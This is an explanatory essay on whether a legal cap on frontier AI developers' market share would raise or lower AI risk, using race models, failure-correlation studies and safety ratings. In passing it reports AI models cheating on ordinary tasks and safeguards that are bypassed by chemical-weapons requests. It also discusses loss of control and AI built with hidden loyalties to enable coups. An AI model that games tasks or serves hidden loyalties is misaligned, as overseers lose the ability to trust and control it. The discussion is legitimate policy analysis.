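# Would capping any developer's market share make frontier AI safer or more dangerous?

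## What a market-share cap is and how it would apply to frontier AI

A market-share cap is a legal limit on the fraction of a defined market that one company may supply, regardless of how it won its customers. Governments have tried such limits in a few industries. In artificial intelligence, a cap would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Under a 30 percent cap, a developer with 45 percent of the market would have to give up a third of its sales, even if all its customers wanted to stay.

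A cap would affect safety by changing the race between these companies. A developer that releases a more capable model before its rivals gains customers, and it can lose that lead by spending extra months on testing. Developers race partly for the leadership prize, which is the extra value a developer gets from leading the market instead of being one supplier among several. A cap would shrink that prize. It might also draw more companies into the race, divide safety budgets among them and change who must agree before anyone can slow down. These effects push safety in opposite directions, and it is not obvious which is larger.

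As of early December 2026, no government, legislator or research group appears to have publicly proposed a numerical cap on a frontier developer's market share. Many people worry about concentration in AI, but they have asked for other remedies, and their arguments do not amount to support for a cap.

### How a cap differs from neighbouring policies

A market-share cap applies to growth of every kind for as long as the law is in force. Merger control stops companies from combining when the result would have too much power over a market, but it doesn't restrict a company that grows by attracting customers. A break-up splits an existing company once, and one of the pieces may later regain the old share.

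A market-share cap limits a developer's size relative to its competitors, whereas a limit on computing power sets an absolute ceiling, such as a maximum number of arithmetic operations for training a model. If all developers double their sales and their training runs in the same year, their shares don't change and the cap has no effect. A company with 5 percent of the market could train the most dangerous model in the world without coming near the cap.

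The remedies that people have proposed for AI work differently again. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a report from Vanderbilt University, recommends that companies selling access to their models treat outside application builders neutrally, a rule modeled on net neutrality for broadband. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) want to bar model providers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality against startups that compete with the providers' own applications. A company could obey either rule and still serve the whole market. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would change who owns AI companies. As the think tank American Action Forum describes it, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the US Treasury, which would then own half the company. This plan also sets no limit on how much the company may sell.

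### A share of what?

Before a cap can be enforced, the law must define a market and a way to measure each company's share of it. These choices determine which companies the cap binds, meaning those whose share would otherwise exceed it. On figures from late 2026, a 30 percent cap would very likely bind Anthropic if share were measured by revenue, and OpenAI if it were measured by visits to chatbot websites. If share were measured by the text that models process on one large trading platform, the cap would bind the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If it were measured by computing power, the cap might not bind any company.

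Anthropic reported annualised revenue of about $81 billion as of 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report with anonymous sources, cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Calculating market shares would require comparable figures for Google and all other developers, but these two figures show how large the market would have to be for each company to stay under a 30 percent cap. Anthropic would stay under it only if the whole market were worth more than $270 billion a year, which would require the companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI to earn about $139 billion between them. OpenAI would be under the cap if those other companies earned about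 $36 billion.

A regulator could not use these numbers as they stand. An annualised run rate, as Forlini explains, projects the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day over a full year, and OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its own. A regulator would also have to decide which company to credit with a sale. Chilson (2025), in testimony to the US Congress, gave the example of a smartphone app that sends its questions to an OpenAI model, which runs in a Microsoft data centre on Nvidia chips. One payment by the app's user provides revenue to four companies. Developers also record such sales differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from a research group that tracks the industry, records that Anthropic counts all the revenue from products that other companies run on its models, while OpenAI, before 2026, counted only 20 percent. In a market-share calculation,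 the same $100 from a customer could thus count as $100 for one developer and $20 for another.

OpenAI is back on top when market share is measured by users. According to the analytics company Similarweb, ChatGPT drew 55.7 percent of worldwide traffic to generative AI websites in October 2026, Gemini 24.2 percent and Claude 11.5 percent. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives these figures alongside a count of assistant apps by another company, Sensor Tower, in which ChatGPT had 46.4 percent at the end of May. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that the product had not dropped below half before. On either count Google is a few points under a 30 percent cap, and a small change in how share is defined would put it over. Similarweb, for example, leaves out mobile apps, and Gemini gets much of its use through Google's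 Android phones.

User counts are no easier to compare. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that Gemini passed that mark in August. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of OpenAI's product leads, gives ChatGPT 1.2 billion weekly users. Someone who opens an app once a month counts in a monthly total but may well be missing from a weekly one. Gemini's billion also excludes AI Mode in Google Search, 林 notes, which has more than a billion monthly users. A lawmaker would have to decide whether someone using Google Search counts as a customer of frontier AI.

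Tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, come closer to measuring work done. OpenRouter, a service that gives software builders access to models from many companies, processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. DeepSeek's two most popular models handled 80.4 trillion of them, about 38 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). These figures exclude developers' direct sales and consumer apps, so they don't measure DeepSeek's share of the world market. They do show that a developer's share of tokens can differ widely from its share of spending. Yicai Global adds that the Chinese models have trouble turning their traffic into income. Google overtook Anthropic in money spent on OpenRouter on 30 November, for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending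 Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

The last candidate is computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of it five American developers used in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. The middle estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI (28 percent of the five developers' total), 1.58 million for Google DeepMind (26 percent), 1.19 million for Anthropic (19 percent), just under a million for Meta's AI lab (16 percent) and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (10 percent). The error ranges are wide enough that OpenAI or Google DeepMind could be above 30 percent. If the market includes all the AI chips in the world, OpenAI's share falls to between 10 and 15 percent, and the five together probably used less than half, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Ranking companies by the chips they own gives a different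 order, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and Google owned the most.

Unlike the other measures, computing power covers research and training as well as serving customers. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 computing power for research and training, and the other half to serve customers. A cap on sales would not apply to the research and training half.

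Any of these measures also needs a definition of "frontier." One possible model is Anthropic's proposal for mandatory safety testing, which Quartz (2026) reported in June. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Broadening the definition would only bring more companies under a testing rule, but under a share cap it would also increase the size of the total market, so the largest developer could grow further before reaching the cap.

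### Why the market concentrates

A cap would work against forces that favour large suppliers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, attribute the main one to the structure of costs. A developer pays for training once, and answering each additional question costs little, so the developer with the most customers can spread its training costs over the most people. They cite one estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that such spending on frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. If training costs triple every year, a market of fixed size can support fewer and fewer companies.

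The market has grown, though. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Over the same year, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Revenue and the cost of entry seem to be rising at a similar pace, which may be why several developers are still competing. Investors are covering part of that cost. Forlini cites a projection that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in cash this year.

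Users also help make a dominant position more stable, because their conversations give a developer more training data and people who have settled on one assistant tend not to switch. Korinek and Vipra do not think user data is the main source of better models, and they cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from data can even favour the developer that is behind, provided each extra batch of data helps much less than the one before. They take more seriously a feedback loop that older digital markets lacked, in which a developer with better models uses them in its own research and so builds the next model faster. If progress does not get harder too quickly, the leader gets further ahead with each new model.

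Frontier AI has had only a few serious suppliers, but so far none has kept the lead. Korinek and Vipra reproduce figures showing that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft, which sold services built on the same GPT-4 models, had 30 percent, and Google had 7 percent. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had only $9 billion of the $30 billion in revenue that it and OpenAI earned together. By the end of July 2026 it had reportedly reached $65 billion, well ahead of OpenAI. A revenue cap drafted that January with OpenAI in mind would have applied to Anthropic by the summer.

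### A worked example

Invented numbers make the mechanics easier to follow. Suppose four developers share a market, and the government sets a cap of 30 percent.

| Developer | Share before the cap | Share under a 30 percent cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 30 |
| C | 15 | 24 |
| D | 10 | 16 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 3,250 | 2,632 |

A has to give up 15 points. B is already at the limit and cannot take any of them, so all 15 go to C and D. If C and D split them in proportion to their own size, three to two, C gains 9 points and D gains 6.

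The bottom row shows the sum of the squared market shares, which competition authorities commonly use to measure concentration. The cap reduces it from 45² + 30² + 15² + 10² = 3,250 to 30² + 30² + 24² + 16² = 2,632. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500, so this cap moves the market most of the way to an even split.

A cap also sets a minimum number of companies. Three suppliers at 30 percent each cover 90 percent of demand, and the remaining 10 percent goes unmet unless a fourth company serves it. In general, a cap of *c* percent requires at least 100/*c* suppliers, rounded up: two for a cap of 50, four for 30, five for 20. If the law measures shares against actual sales instead of estimated demand, three companies cannot all comply with a 30 percent cap, because their shares always add up to 100. With exactly four, none may fall below 10 percent, and the other three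 could not all comply if D closed. If D closed after the cap took effect and its customers left the market, A's share would rise from 30 percent to nearly 36 without any new sales.

The table's figures hold only if C and D can absorb everyone A turns away, and they may not have the chips or the quality to do so. Under a 30 percent cap, A and B can hold at most 60 percent of the market between them, so C and D must supply at least 40 percent. C and D start with 25 of the 100 units sold. If they cannot expand at all, those 25 units must make up 40 percent of the remaining market, which therefore has to shrink to 62.5 units. A and B would each drop to 18.75. B would lose more than a third of its sales because C and D could not grow, even though B had not exceeded the cap. Much of the dispute over caps is about where turned-away customers would go, including whether they would go to suppliers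 outside the law's reach.

### How a capped company could comply

Raising prices is the simplest way to lose customers. Suppose A loses about 2 percent of its volume for each 1 percent it adds to the price. It would then lose a third of its volume by raising prices about 22 percent. If the cap counts revenue, the higher price partly offsets the lost sales, so A would have to raise prices 50 percent to cut its revenue by a third. If each 1 percent increase loses only 1 percent of volume, no price increase will reduce revenue. A could also stay under a revenue cap by giving some of its product away. Meta gave away its Llama models, though for other reasons. It published their trained parameters so that others could run them, and Korinek and Vipra note that these open-weight models therefore had no place in a ranking by revenue, however many people used them.

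A could instead ration access through waiting lists or usage limits, and would presumably keep its most profitable customers. It could also license its model to C and D, who would sell it under their own names. If the law assigned market share to the seller rather than the developer, this would satisfy the cap even though the same people would still be using the same model. Or A could sell a division, such as its coding business, though the buyer would need a model of comparable quality to run it.

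Each of these routes leaves A with spare chips. If half of A's computing power serves customers, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, then losing a third of its sales frees a sixth of the total, and using that for research would increase A's research computing by a third. A could give up the capacity instead, but contracts may make that hard. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to a filing described by EconoTimes.

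A cap is also hard to apply to new capabilities, because whoever first sells a model that can do something no other model can do holds 100 percent of the market for it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a market defined as "models as capable as GPT-4" would have had one supplier. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with better models by November 2024. If a 30 percent cap had applied to that narrow market from the start, OpenAI could not lawfully have sold GPT-4 until three other developers caught up, so the cap would in effect have banned being the first to sell a new capability. Under a broad definition, such as all spending on language models, a new capability starts as a small share of the total, and the cap would not restrict it until its use had spread. A grace period for new products would be a compromise, but a developer that replaces its best model every few months might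 never leave it.

### What "safer" means

Four different dangers come up in arguments about concentration, and a cap need not move them in the same direction.

- Accident or loss of control. An AI system acts in harmful ways that its developer did not intend and cannot stop. One careless developer may be enough, whatever its share of sales.
- Misuse. A person uses a model to build a biological weapon, for example, or to attack a power grid. Here it matters how many companies offer a sufficiently capable model, and how well the least guarded of them screens its customers.
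- Simultaneous failure. Many organisations rely on one model and a single fault hits them all at once. This is the danger that market share tracks most directly: a fault in A's model reaches 45 percent of the example market before the cap and 30 percent after it, unless C and D are reselling A's model under licence.
- Concentrated power. Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI comes to do most cognitive work, a concentrated market would give whoever controls it power far beyond the economic kind.

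The dangers listed in Anthropic's June 2026 framework, according to Quartz, are biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI development. The list does not include simultaneous failure or concentrated power, which are the main worry for many critics of large technology companies. Two people can therefore disagree about a cap simply because they are worried about different dangers.

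In formal models of safety races, the hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.1 percent adds up to a 5.8 percent chance of catastrophe over five years. Doubling the hazard and halving the period gives the same total. A policy that makes each month safer can therefore fail to reduce the overall risk if it also prolongs the dangerous period, and a faster race is not necessarily worse if it ends sooner.

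In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two developers can each test a new model for one month or for six. Each earns 3 if both test for six months, and 2 if both test for one month, because hasty releases lose them some trust. If only one releases early, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each developer earns more by releasing early whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both test for one month and earn 2, although both would prefer to test for six and earn 3. This equilibrium is a race to the bottom, in which developers release sooner or less safely than they would all prefer because each fears losing to the others. The payoff of 4 includes the leadership prize, which a cap would reduce. Whether the reduction would be large enough to change the developers' choice depends on the size of the prize and on how many developers face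 the same choice.

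## The case that a cap would make AI safer

Nobody appears to have proposed a cap on frontier developers, so anyone defending one has to borrow arguments for other policies. The best case combines three of them: a cap would give developers less reason to hurry, limit the damage when one model fails, and stop any single company from becoming too powerful.

### Less reason to hurry

This argument has two premises: developers cut testing short mainly because releasing first can win a lasting lead, and a cap would make such a lead worth less. If both are true, a developer would give up less under a cap by spending another month on testing.

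A cap could end the race to the bottom between the two developers who choose between one month of testing and six. Without a cap, a developer that releases early while its rival waits earns 4, and the rival earns 1. Suppose a cap makes the early developer turn away customers worth 1.2, and they all go to the rival. The early developer then earns 2.8 and the rival 2.2. Each developer now does better by testing for six months, whatever the other does. It earns 3 instead of 2.8 if the other also waits, and 2.2 instead of 2 if the other releases early. But if the cap is so loose that the early developer turns away customers worth less than 1, both developers still release after a month.

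Economists know this effect well but usually consider it a drawback. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a guide for US policymakers, notes that competition can reduce what a company gains from a new product, because rivals may find it easier to copy the product and catch up. Corrigan wants faster innovation and does not propose a cap, but someone who thinks frontier AI is moving too fast could welcome this effect.

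The main objection is that developers race for more than customers. A lead also attracts investors and researchers, and it gives the developer a better model for building the next one. Under a 30 percent cap, a developer with 10 percent of the market would still have every reason to hurry until it reached 30. A defender can reply that the cap only needs to remove enough of the reasons to race to change a developer's decision about the next month of testing. If the developer with 10 percent had hoped to reach 60, it would now have less to gain. But a developer that never expected to pass 30 percent would behave as it does now. Game theorists have modelled how racers respond to a smaller prize, but we can't tell from the logic alone how large the response would be.

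### Limiting the damage of one failure

The second argument for a cap is that it could reduce simultaneous failures. West (2023) warned the US Senate that concentration among AI companies could create single points of failure, with effects throughout the economy. Corrigan's example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which disabled computer systems at airports, hospitals and government agencies. A cap would spread customers over more suppliers, so less of the economy would stop at once if those suppliers' models fail at different times.

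Suppose each model has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. With one supplier, the whole market has a 2 percent chance of failing. With four equal suppliers, at least two must fail for half the market to go down. If their failures are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.98⁴, or 92.24 percent, and the chance that exactly one fails is 4 × 0.02 × 0.98³, or 7.53 percent. That leaves about 0.23 percent for two or more. If all four always fail together, the chance is 2 percent, the same as with one supplier. The table adds two cases in between, in which part of each model's 2 percent risk comes from a cause that affects all four at once.

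| Suppliers | Yearly chance that half the market or more fails |
|---|---|
| One | 2% |
| Four, independent | 0.23% |
| Four, a tenth of the risk shared | 0.39% |
| Four, half of the risk shared | 1.06% |
| Four, all of the risk shared | 2% |

The average loss is 2 percent of the market per year in every row, so having four suppliers doesn't reduce it. With four independent suppliers, the chance that at least one fails is 7.8 percent, so small failures become more common as large ones become rarer. This helps if the damage grows faster than the share of the market that fails. If a quarter of hospitals lose their AI systems, the others can take some of their patients, which is impossible if every hospital loses its systems. But it increases the risk from dangers such as loss of control, where one failed model may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

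The comparison with a monopoly also overstates what a cap would achieve, because frontier AI already has several suppliers. In the worked example, developers A to D hold 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent of the market. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing at least half the market is 0.12 percent with or without a 30 percent cap. The cap does more to prevent slightly smaller failures. It cuts the chance of losing at least 40 percent of the market from 2.1 percent to 0.23 percent, because A's failure alone would no longer take down 45 percent.

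### Do different companies' models fail together?

All of this depends on how independent the failures are. Security researchers raised this problem long before language models existed. In 2002, Microsoft Windows accounted for 94 percent of consumer operating systems sold in the United States. A year later, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's near-monopoly was itself a security risk. They distinguished spare capacity from diversity. A second computer of the same kind protects against random faults, but protecting against a worm that exploits a flaw in both machines requires a different kind of computer.

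Frontier models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 companies on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2 percent) wrong. Chen's estimate based on the overlap in errors between pairs of models was only about 2 percent, so a regulator who compared models two at a time would underestimate how often they all fail. In a smaller pool of 15 models, errors were only slightly less correlated when the models came from different companies. The average correlation (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical) was 0.46 for two models from different companies and 0.53 for two from the same company.

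Models also tend to be wrong in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors, so the benefit of using several suppliers may shrink as models improve. In one of its datasets, a model from Google and a model from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link.

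Some pairs of models do differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured errors on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. On tasks like these, a cap would give customers more diversity if it moved them from Claude to Gemini, but almost none if it moved them within the cluster. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to tell such cases apart. They used a file-compression program to measure how similarly 38 models structure their answers. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers. When they chose groups of five models for diversity and had each group vote, those groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

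Wrong answers on tests are only a rough guide to the failures that matter here. A power cut at one developer's data centre need not affect its rivals, so outages may be more independent across developers than wrong answers are. But many developers rent their computers from the same few companies. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, puts the combined share of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing at two-thirds in its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025). A cap on model sales would not change that share.

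A defender of the cap can accept all this and still argue that partial independence is better than none. If half the risk is shared, having four suppliers still cuts the chance of a failure across half the market from 2 percent to about 1 percent. This benefit disappears if the new suppliers only resell the capped developer's model.

### Algorithmic monoculture

A shared model can also do harm without failing. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its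 list.

If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had made its own ranking, it might have noticed a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, losing this second opinion can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. However good the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose to use, even though they would hire better people on average if neither did. Sensible customers can therefore end up with too little variety by their own choice, and in that case a cap could improve on what the market does by itself.

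Raghavan later co-wrote a detailed defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). He and Hedden point out that models of this kind assume different algorithms make independent errors, which they find implausible because developers train on overlapping data. They also expect firms to seek new information when it gives them an advantage, which limits how bad a monoculture can get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

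Hedden and Raghavan add that one supplier could combine many algorithms into a single ranking. In their hiring simulations, a combined ranking picked the best candidates, separate rankings came a close second, and one ordinary shared ranking did worst. The objection they take most seriously is that a single algorithm explores too little. If everyone learns from the same results, a good option that does badly at first by chance may never be tried again. In their simplest model, separate groups that learn independently are more likely to discover which of two options is better.

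This defence is less reassuring about frontier AI than about hiring. A combined ranking needs several different algorithms, which a market with one dominant developer might not produce. The damage in hiring is also limited, because the number of jobs is roughly fixed and a bad algorithm mostly changes who gets them. Nothing similar limits the damage when hospitals, banks and power companies lose the same model at once. Hedden and Raghavan concentrate on hiring and leave other fields, including medicine, to later work. They also cite critics who would make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending. That proposal resembles a market-share cap, but it concerns screening applicants, not frontier AI.

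### Keeping power dispersed

The third argument would matter even if every model worked perfectly. Its premises are that control of advanced AI could give a company power that governments and competitors cannot check, and that a company gains this power by becoming the main supplier. A cap would prevent any company from becoming the main supplier.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead. Leaders could replace staff with systems that obey only them, developers could build hidden loyalties into the systems they sell, or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves.

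Antimonopoly writers also worry about more ordinary uses of power. The Open Markets Institute notes that Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and argues that concentration leaves such customers with few alternatives. It recommends measures other than a cap on market share: antitrust enforcement, selling off parts of companies, regulating cloud computing as a public utility and building public computing capacity. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) also favours tools other than a cap, drawn from antitrust and utility law, including rules against discrimination and publicly provided alternatives.

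A cap on sales works best against the power a developer gets from customers who depend on it. Under any cap below 50 percent, at least two companies would have to act together to cut off or manipulate half the market. Customers could also turn to other suppliers, although those suppliers might be at their own caps. In the worked example, a customer that A cut off could go to C or D but not to B.

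Hidden loyalties are harder to address with a cap, because the customers who matter most may be a tiny part of the market. If the armed forces accounted for 2 percent of all AI sales, one developer could supply every military system in the country and still be far below a 30 percent cap. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest a more direct rule: governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. No limit on suppliers, however, would stop a head of government from buying systems loyal to them personally from four companies instead of one.

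A cap on sales may do nothing to prevent exclusive access to a powerful capability, because a developer that keeps its best model for internal use has no sales of it to count. Sales pay for research, so in the long run a company with fewer customers will probably find it harder to get far ahead. In the short run, however, investors can make up the difference, and a capped developer can move chips from serving customers to research. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose instead that developers share their most capable systems with several outside parties, so that no small group has exclusive access to them. A cap could work against this, since a developer could comply by letting fewer people use its best model.

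## The case that a cap would make AI more dangerous

Most customers that a capped developer turns away will keep using AI, so the effect on safety depends partly on who serves them next. Opponents of a cap can argue that the new suppliers would be less careful, that a cap would shorten the lead that lets a front-runner be cautious, and that it would increase the number of companies where a single failure could be catastrophic.

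### Less careful suppliers

In the example market, a 30 percent cap moves 15 points of demand from A to C and D. Suppose each point supplied by A or B causes one unit of harm, and each point supplied by C or D causes three. Before the cap, A and B supply 75 points and C and D supply 25, so total harm is 75 + 75 = 150 units. After the cap, A and B supply 60 points and C and D supply 40, so total harm is 60 + 120 = 180 units, a fifth more, although no company has become less careful. To offset this increase, the cap's other effects, such as giving developers less reason to hurry, would have to make every supplier's product one-sixth less harmful.

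If all four developers are equally careful, the total is 100 units with or without the cap. If A is careless and causes three units per point while the others cause one, the cap reduces the total from 190 to 160. The argument therefore works only if the developers that lose customers are more careful than the ones that gain them.

Independent ratings mostly favour the best-known developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and protects whistleblowers. Scores follow the American school scale, from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The last column shows each company's grade for preparing for the risk that very advanced AI escapes human control.

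| Developer | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

These grades are for a company's practices, so Meta's score being half of Anthropic's doesn't mean that an hour of using Meta's model does twice the harm. On loss of control, moving customers from a developer with a D+ to one with an F may make little difference.

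Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose figures come closer to measuring harm per unit of use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of its runs on ordinary tasks, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 percent. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons got past Astra's safeguards 1.4 percent of the time and Neon's 5.7 percent. A threefold difference in harm is therefore plausible, but the gap here is between two of the three best-rated developers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) likewise reports that the strength of four leading models' safeguards varies more than a hundredfold, with Google's and xAI's far weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Google is one of the largest companies in the world, so size alone doesn't make a developer careful.

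The effect on safety then depends largely on which developer the cap binds. A cap on revenue would very likely bind Anthropic, and any customers who switched would move to a supplier with a lower overall grade. If OpenRouter were representative of the whole market, a cap on tokens would bind DeepSeek, whose customers would probably move to a safer supplier.

A 30 percent cap on each developer's share of website visits would force OpenAI to turn visitors away from ChatGPT. If those visitors spread over the other suppliers in proportion to their size, Gemini would reach the cap too. On Similarweb's October figures, Claude would then rise to about 23 percent, and the combined share of suppliers outside the top three would rise from 8.6 percent to about 17 percent. A 20 percent cap would be worse, because the three best-rated developers could serve at most 60 percent of the market and companies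 rated D+ or lower would have to serve the rest.

### Suppliers beyond the law's reach

Some customers would move to suppliers that a cap can't cover. An American law could limit a Chinese company's sales in the United States, but when a business downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, a regulator has no sale to count.

These models are also cheap. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that, at the developers' list prices, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. There seems to be no public data on where customers go when a frontier developer turns them away, but a company whose bill has just gone up would have reason to consider the cheaper models.

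Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. The safeguards are often weak to begin with. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents.

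The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself during a security breach. If open models help defenders as much as attackers, a cap that moves customers to them may do little harm.

Harm per unit of use also measures some dangers better than others. The number of mistakes AI agents make probably grows with the amount of work people give them. Deliberate misuse depends more on the supplier with the weakest safeguards, however small it is. A cap that sent ordinary customers to that supplier would help pay for a more capable model, though it wouldn't make the current one easier to abuse.

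One objection is that governments should deal with careless suppliers directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. If such a law brought all suppliers up to the same standard, a cap would no longer send anyone to a more harmful product. But none of the three was law in early December 2026, and no regulator can recall weights that people have already downloaded. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review scheme covers closed frontier models but reportedly leaves out open-source ones. A government that wanted both policies would do better to set the safety standard before the cap.

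### What a lead is worth

A developer that is six months ahead can spend almost six months on extra testing and still release first. If its closest rival starts progressing 25 percent faster, the rival will reach the leader's current level in only 4.8 months. If the rival keeps up that pace and the leader doesn't speed up, the lead will be gone in two years.

A cap could fund this kind of catching up, but mostly for the developers furthest behind. In the example market, C and D each sell 60 percent more under the cap, while A sells a third less. But B, A's closest rival by sales, gains nothing because it is already at the limit. A's lead over B would shrink only if losing revenue slowed A's research, and A might instead move its idle chips into research and pull further ahead.

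People who defend computer systems also benefit from a lead. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to secure their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. On its cyber tests, the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If a cap sent more money to companies that publish their weights, defenders would probably have even less time.

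In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model after the model found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In June, the company released a successor with stronger safeguards to the public, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is an example of a leading developer being cautious, but it isn't clear evidence that a long lead makes developers more cautious. UK AISI tested Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month and found that both showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever measured, so Anthropic held back even with a strong competitor close by.

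### One project instead of several

If long leads let developers be more cautious, it might make sense to merge developers instead of capping them. Hadshar and Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A merged project could pool the West's computing power and gain a longer lead over China. It could then slow down during the period Hadshar and Davidson consider crucial, between AI that matches humans and AI that far surpasses them.

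They doubt it would work out that way. China might merge its own developers in response, or try harder to steal the Western model. A single project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had merged the industry to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. They argue that competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. They tentatively conclude that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

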